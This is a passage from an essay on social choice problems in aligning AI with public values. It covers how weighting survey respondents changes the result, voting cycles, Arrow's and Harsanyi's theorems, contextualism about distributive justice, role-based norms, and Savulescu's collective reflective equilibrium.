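- by users: 0.3 × 35 + 0.7 × 75 = 63%
- with the countries weighted equally: 0.5 × 35 + 0.5 × 75 = 55%

The rule loses if every person counts equally and wins under either of the other methods. If *w* is country A's weight, support is (75 − 40*w*) per cent, so the rule has a majority whenever *w* is below 0.625. The developer can't determine from the survey what *w* should be, so it could truthfully announce either that most people support the rule or that most people oppose it.

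The developer could avoid the choice by using a different rule in each country. That works for a village fund in A, but not for a charity that raises money in both countries and has to divide it between them.

Weighting by users also lets people manipulate the result. If a company that dislikes the rule pays for free accounts in country A until 65 per cent of users live there, support falls to 49 per cent and the rule loses, though nobody has changed their mind. Baum (2024) warns about this kind of problem in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*. Once a system follows society's values, anyone who wants to control it has a reason to change those values. In the extreme case, according to GCRI's summary of the paper, they might try to change who belongs to the society, through fertility policy or genocide.

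### Which of a person's views to use

Even one person can give the developer conflicting answers. Baum imagines an environmentalist who drives fast. A car that learned from her driving would speed, while one based on her answers about how she ought to drive would save energy. The developer could defend either car as following her real values. If it chooses between them by judging which result is better, it is relying on its own moral view.

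Different ways of measuring people's views can give very different results. A review cited by Baum covered 41 studies of how much people discount future gains and losses. The estimated rates ran from −6 per cent, which means caring more about the future than the present, to infinity, which means not caring about the future at all. Some of this variation arose because the studies asked about different things, such as money and health, but much of it seems to come from the methods researchers used.

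A developer might instead try to work out what people would think after careful reflection, as Yudkowsky proposed. This raises the earlier problem of formal and substantive checks, and people can also reflect in more than one way. Reflecting in a group can correct a person's mistakes, but it can also push her to conform. More reflection also doesn't always improve people's views, as Benatar's case suggests.

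Someone also has to apply the public's principles to particular answers. According to *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025), the people who rate a model's answers have to interpret principles and settle conflicts between them, much as judges do, but with too little scrutiny. Razeghi's *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) cites findings that the principles conflict or favour neither answer in a substantial portion of rating data. A developer could therefore survey a large number of citizens about principles and still leave a small group of raters to decide what those principles mean in practice.

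### When majorities go round in a circle

Voting may fail to produce a winner even when everyone agrees on who should vote. Suppose the public is split into three equal groups that rank the principles as follows:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Need | Desert | Equality |
| Group 2 | Desert | Equality | Need |
| Group 3 | Equality | Need | Desert |

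Groups 1 and 3 prefer need to desert, groups 1 and 2 prefer desert to equality, and groups 2 and 3 prefer equality to need. Whichever principle the developer chooses, there is another that two-thirds of the public would prefer.

The Marquis de Condorcet described this problem in 1785. Voting in rounds only hides it, because the developer can get any result it likes by choosing the order of the votes. If people first choose between need and desert, need wins and then loses to equality. If they first choose between desert and equality, desert wins and then loses to need. Giving points for first and second choices doesn't help here, because all three principles get the same score.

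In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that such problems go beyond any one voting method. With three or more options, no method of combining people's rankings into a collective one can always meet a short list of reasonable conditions, unless one person's ranking always prevails. *Learning How to Vote with Principles* (2024) reports that researchers can use the theorem to prove that no AI system can treat all its users and supervisors equally. This is less alarming than it sounds because Arrow's conditions have to hold for every possible set of rankings, and in many real disputes one option beats all the others.

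A developer could also consider how strongly people feel. If group 1 cares a lot about need and the others care little about their rankings, need might be the best choice. But this requires comparing the strength of different people's feelings. Baum adds that people regard some values as beyond trade-offs. One person might think that heavy pollution should never be allowed, and another that restrictions on driving should never be allowed. Each would insist that her value should outweigh any amount of the other's. Capping the strength of both views would misrepresent them.

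The usual theoretical argument for adding up strengths is a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) discuss in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. Suppose that the system and every person choose consistently when outcomes are uncertain, and that the system always follows a preference everyone shares. Then the system must act as if it were maximising a weighted sum of how well the outcome satisfies each person:

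U = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

The theorem doesn't determine what the weights should be, so a developer who accepts it still has to decide how much each person counts, as in the two-country example.

### What contextualism would change

These methods all combine answers to a single question, such as whether the system should distribute by need. If people are contextualists in practice, the answer depends on who is sharing.

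Suppose 90 per cent of people favour dividing money by need within a family, but only 10 per cent favour it among colleagues. If half the survey questions are about families and half about work, average support for need is 50 per cent. A developer who saw only the average would think the public was evenly split, though people largely agree about each case. A compromise that gave need half the weight everywhere would satisfy almost nobody.

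The average also depends on the mix of questions. If there are three questions about work for every one about families, average support for dividing by need falls to 30 per cent. A system that followed the overall majority would then divide a family's money by some other principle, against the wishes of nine people in ten.

The developer should therefore count the answers for each relationship separately. This might break the cycle, because group 1 may have been imagining a family, group 2 a firm and group 3 fellow citizens. If Miller is right, most people in all three groups would choose need when asked about a family. But people may disagree about the same relationship, as Norwegian and Chinese participants did about the lottery winner, so a cycle could still occur.

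In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Kevin Baum and Marija Slavkovik distinguish combining moral considerations from combining people's views. An average of 50 per cent might come from people who are each torn between need and desert, or from a public split into two hostile camps. A developer could try to settle the conflict within each person with a better theory of how need and desert fit together, but the conflict between the camps needs a fair way to deal with disagreement.

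*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) describes one design in which people would rank a model's answers and say how well each answer satisfies principles from a fixed list. The system would then learn to rate answers by each principle separately and to combine the ratings. To allow for contextualism, the developer could let the combination vary with the relationship between the people involved, so that need counts for much more between sisters than between business partners.

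Someone still has to decide which differences between cases count as differences of context. A respondent might say that housing should be allocated by need unless the applicant is an immigrant, and call that a separate context. Miller can answer that an immigrant and a native who apply to the same council have the same relationship to it. But this answer comes from his theory, and the respondent would reject it.

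### Norms for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning each AI system with standards appropriate to its social role, rather than with the preferences of users, developers or humanity. The people with a stake in that role would negotiate and agree on these standards.

For example, a tutor shouldn't just give a pupil the answers, even if the pupil would prefer that. A recruiter should judge applicants by how well they would do the job, even if the manager wants to hire her nephew. People already have fairly detailed expectations of tutors and recruiters, so a developer wouldn't have to start from an abstract theory of justice. The proposal partly resembles contextualism, in that what counts as right depends on a relationship. But role norms mainly cover what the system owes people, not what people owe each other. A good adviser, for instance, would take equal care over a family's money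 and a firm's, but might recommend dividing the two differently.

The proposal is harder to apply when one assistant fills many roles. A woman might ask the same chatbot to help her son with his homework, rank applicants for a job at her firm, and advise her on lending money to her brother, who also works there. The chatbot could answer the last question as a financial adviser, a friend or a personnel manager, and the advice might differ. It could ask her which role she wants, but then she could choose the one with the most convenient norms. If she tells it to act as her personal assistant while it ranks applicants, the applicants still deserve the fairness a recruiter owes them. The role should therefore depend partly on what the system does to other people.

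Zhi-Xuan and colleagues treat general-purpose assistant as a role of its own, which gives the chatbot some norms to follow whatever the woman asks. But norms general enough to cover homework, hiring and family loans may be as vague as the rules Americans agreed on for Claude. Existing norms can also be unjust, as the norms for wives and servants often were. Negotiating new ones would help only if everyone with a stake had a real say, which again raises the question of who has standing.

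### Principles that people could share

The philosophers Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov argue that crowdsourced opinions, ratings and constitutions all fail where reasonable people disagree about morality. According to MINT's summary of *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*, they think these methods neither give enough reason to believe a controversial answer nor make it legitimate. Other philosophers have proposed ways to consider people's beliefs without simply following the majority.

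To compare these proposals, suppose a city wants an AI system to rank applicants for public housing. In one version, 70 per cent of residents want the system to put applicants from an ethnic minority last. In the other, 90 per cent want the flats to go to the neediest, while 10 per cent think that ranking people by need degrades them and that only a lottery treats them as equals. A good method should keep the prejudiced majority from getting its way in the first version and give weight to the dissenters' objection in the second.

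Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, suggested in 2020 that AI developers look for principles people can accept despite their different moral beliefs. He argued against trying to find the true moral theory and build it into AI, because even if someone found it, many reasonable people would remain unconvinced, and the developer would be imposing it on them. The shared principles might come from what Rawls called an overlapping consensus, in which people support the same principle for different reasons. For example, a Catholic might oppose torture because she believes human life is sacred, and a utilitarian might oppose it because of the suffering it causes.

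There is no consensus in the housing case, because members of the minority object to being put last and most residents object to treating applicants equally. *Aligned with Whom?* (2022) acknowledges that social preferences give a system no guidance where society disagrees. The city still has to allocate the flats, so whoever sets the default would decide. Rawls avoids this problem by requiring agreement only among reasonable people, who accept one another as free and equal. This excludes the prejudice, but it relies on a substantive check. The dissenters could still block the need-based rule, because they are reasonable in this sense.

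Many theorists think that a global consensus already exists on human rights, and Gabriel sees much merit in aligning AI with them. Human rights deal with the prejudiced majority much better, because a right against discrimination holds whatever most residents think. They are little help with the lottery, since either rule could respect people's right to housing. Gabriel recognises that rights not to be harmed have wide support but leave many decisions open, while rights to goods such as housing give more guidance but have less support.

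People can also agree on a word and mean different things by it. Gabriel cites a review of 84 sets of AI guidelines, which found convergence on five principles, including fairness, but very different interpretations of them. *Mapping justice as a plural and contested concept in human-computer interaction* (Rydenfelt and Nelimarkka, 2026) illustrates the problem with COMPAS, a system used in American criminal justice to predict whether offenders will commit more crimes. Someone who thinks markets produce just results might want a system that sets a price for release, as bail already does, while someone who puts need first would want the system to consider how detention affects a person's work and home.

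Gabriel also adapts Rawls's veil of ignorance, asking which principles people would choose for AI if they didn't know who they were or what they believed. They wouldn't put an ethnic minority last, because they might turn out to belong to it. Gabriel expects them to choose different principles for a personal assistant than for a system that runs public services.

However, the veil doesn't remove false beliefs. Someone who wrongly thinks a mild disability ruins a person's life might favour people without disabilities even if she might turn out to be disabled herself. Savulescu and colleagues report that participants in a study about intensive care always gave priority to people without disabilities, even over those with mild ones. They also cite evidence that most people, including doctors, are bad at predicting how they would feel if they were disabled.

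The veil of ignorance helps the dissenters less. In Gabriel's version, they would have to choose without knowing that they find ranking degrading, so the result might protect their interests but still violate their convictions. Real participants behind a veil, like those in Weidinger's experiment, know what they believe and are unaware only of their position.

### Fair processes

In a later paper, *A Matter of Principle?*, Gabriel and Keeling (2025) criticise the common goals of making AI follow human intentions and making it "helpful, honest and harmless". They argue that neither goal gives a system enough guidance when it deals with several parties in different settings, or adequately addresses the need to justify the system's behaviour to everyone it affects. They propose aligning systems with principles that result from fair processes, and expect those principles to vary with context.

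Whether this would stop the prejudiced majority depends on what makes a process fair. A referendum gives everyone one vote, and the ethnic minority would be outvoted. But if a fair process must produce rules that can be justified to everyone affected, the discriminatory rule fails, because nobody could justify it to the applicants at the bottom of the list. Gabriel and Keeling's concern with justification favours this stricter standard. In another paper, Gabriel argues that some AI systems must also support citizens' rights and produce substantively fair outcomes, with particular attention to the worst-off, which a fair vote alone would not guarantee.

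The dissenters could still have a reason to accept the result of a fair process they lost, provided the others listened to them, answered their objection and might reconsider it later. That reason is less convincing if they lose every time. The city could offer them more than a hearing by sorting applicants into a few broad bands of need and drawing lots within each band. The neediest would still come first, but the system would no longer rank people whose needs are almost the same. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims* also recommends some randomness in algorithmic decisions, but for a different reason, which is to respect the different strengths of people's claims.

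### Collective reflective equilibrium

Savulescu and colleagues give a more detailed procedure, which they call "collective reflective equilibrium in practice". It begins with a large survey of what people think about a particular technology. Researchers then screen the answers by checking that the sample represents the population, that people understood the question and had time to think, and that the answers don't depend on mood or wording. Where possible, they also compare people's answers with their behavior.

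Next, a group of policymakers, ethicists, lawyers, scientists and members of the public compares the remaining judgements with the main moral theories and with widely accepted principles. A judgement gains support if it fits several theories. If it conflicts with most reasonable theories, the group dismisses it, however popular it is. The resulting policy then goes through the ordinary democratic process.

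Savulescu and colleagues look for a policy on one subject that people with different theories can support, which makes their method easy to combine with contextualism. Unlike a philosopher seeking her own reflective equilibrium, they don't try to settle which theory is right.

They apply it to the Moral Machine experiment on self-driving cars and add disability as a further example. The table summarises their discussion.

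| Preference | Kantian theory | Utilitarianism | Rawls's veil | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save more people | Against, if it requires equal chances | For | For | Strong claim to shape policy |
| Save the young | Against | For | For, at least when the age gap is large | Needs more deliberation |
| Save women before men | Against | Against | Against | Dismissed |
| Save people without disabilities | Against | Depends on how disability affects well-being | Perhaps, for very severe disabilities | Needs more evidence and deliberation |

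Unlike a referendum, the procedure would stop the prejudiced majority in the housing case, because none of these theories supports putting an ethnic minority last. In *Eliciting normative judgments for ethically and politically legitimate policy-making*, Tsiakiri, Yeo and Savulescu add that referendums often produce crude results that don't show the reasoning behind people's preferences. Prejudice against disabled people is harder to exclude, since a false belief about their well-being can make it look like sound utilitarian reasoning. Savulescu and colleagues recognise this danger and call for better data.

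The screening can also miss problems. Savulescu and colleagues think the Moral Machine data are probably reliable, partly because answers hardly varied with age, education or income, and because people responded similarly to pictures and text. But Bigman and Gray found that most people wanted the car to ignore age when they were given that option. A developer who screened only for differences in wording would have missed this and kept the preference for saving the young.

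Minority views are considered but get little protection. In the intensive care study, 107 of 109 participants would save five lives rather than one, and two would toss a coin. The philosopher John Taurek defended tossing a coin because it gives each person an equal chance. Savulescu and colleagues reject this as a "radical egalitarianism" that few people and few other theories support. The views of those who believe in a housing lottery could be rejected in the same way, even with a serious theory supporting them.

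The results therefore depend heavily on which theories the group consults. A contextualist might object that the table leaves out her theory, and adding it could change some of the results. Savulescu and colleagues favour theories that have survived decades of criticism, but a theory can survive because its critics make the same mistake it does. Aristotle defended slavery, so a panel that consulted the leading philosophers of ancient Greece would have found support for it.
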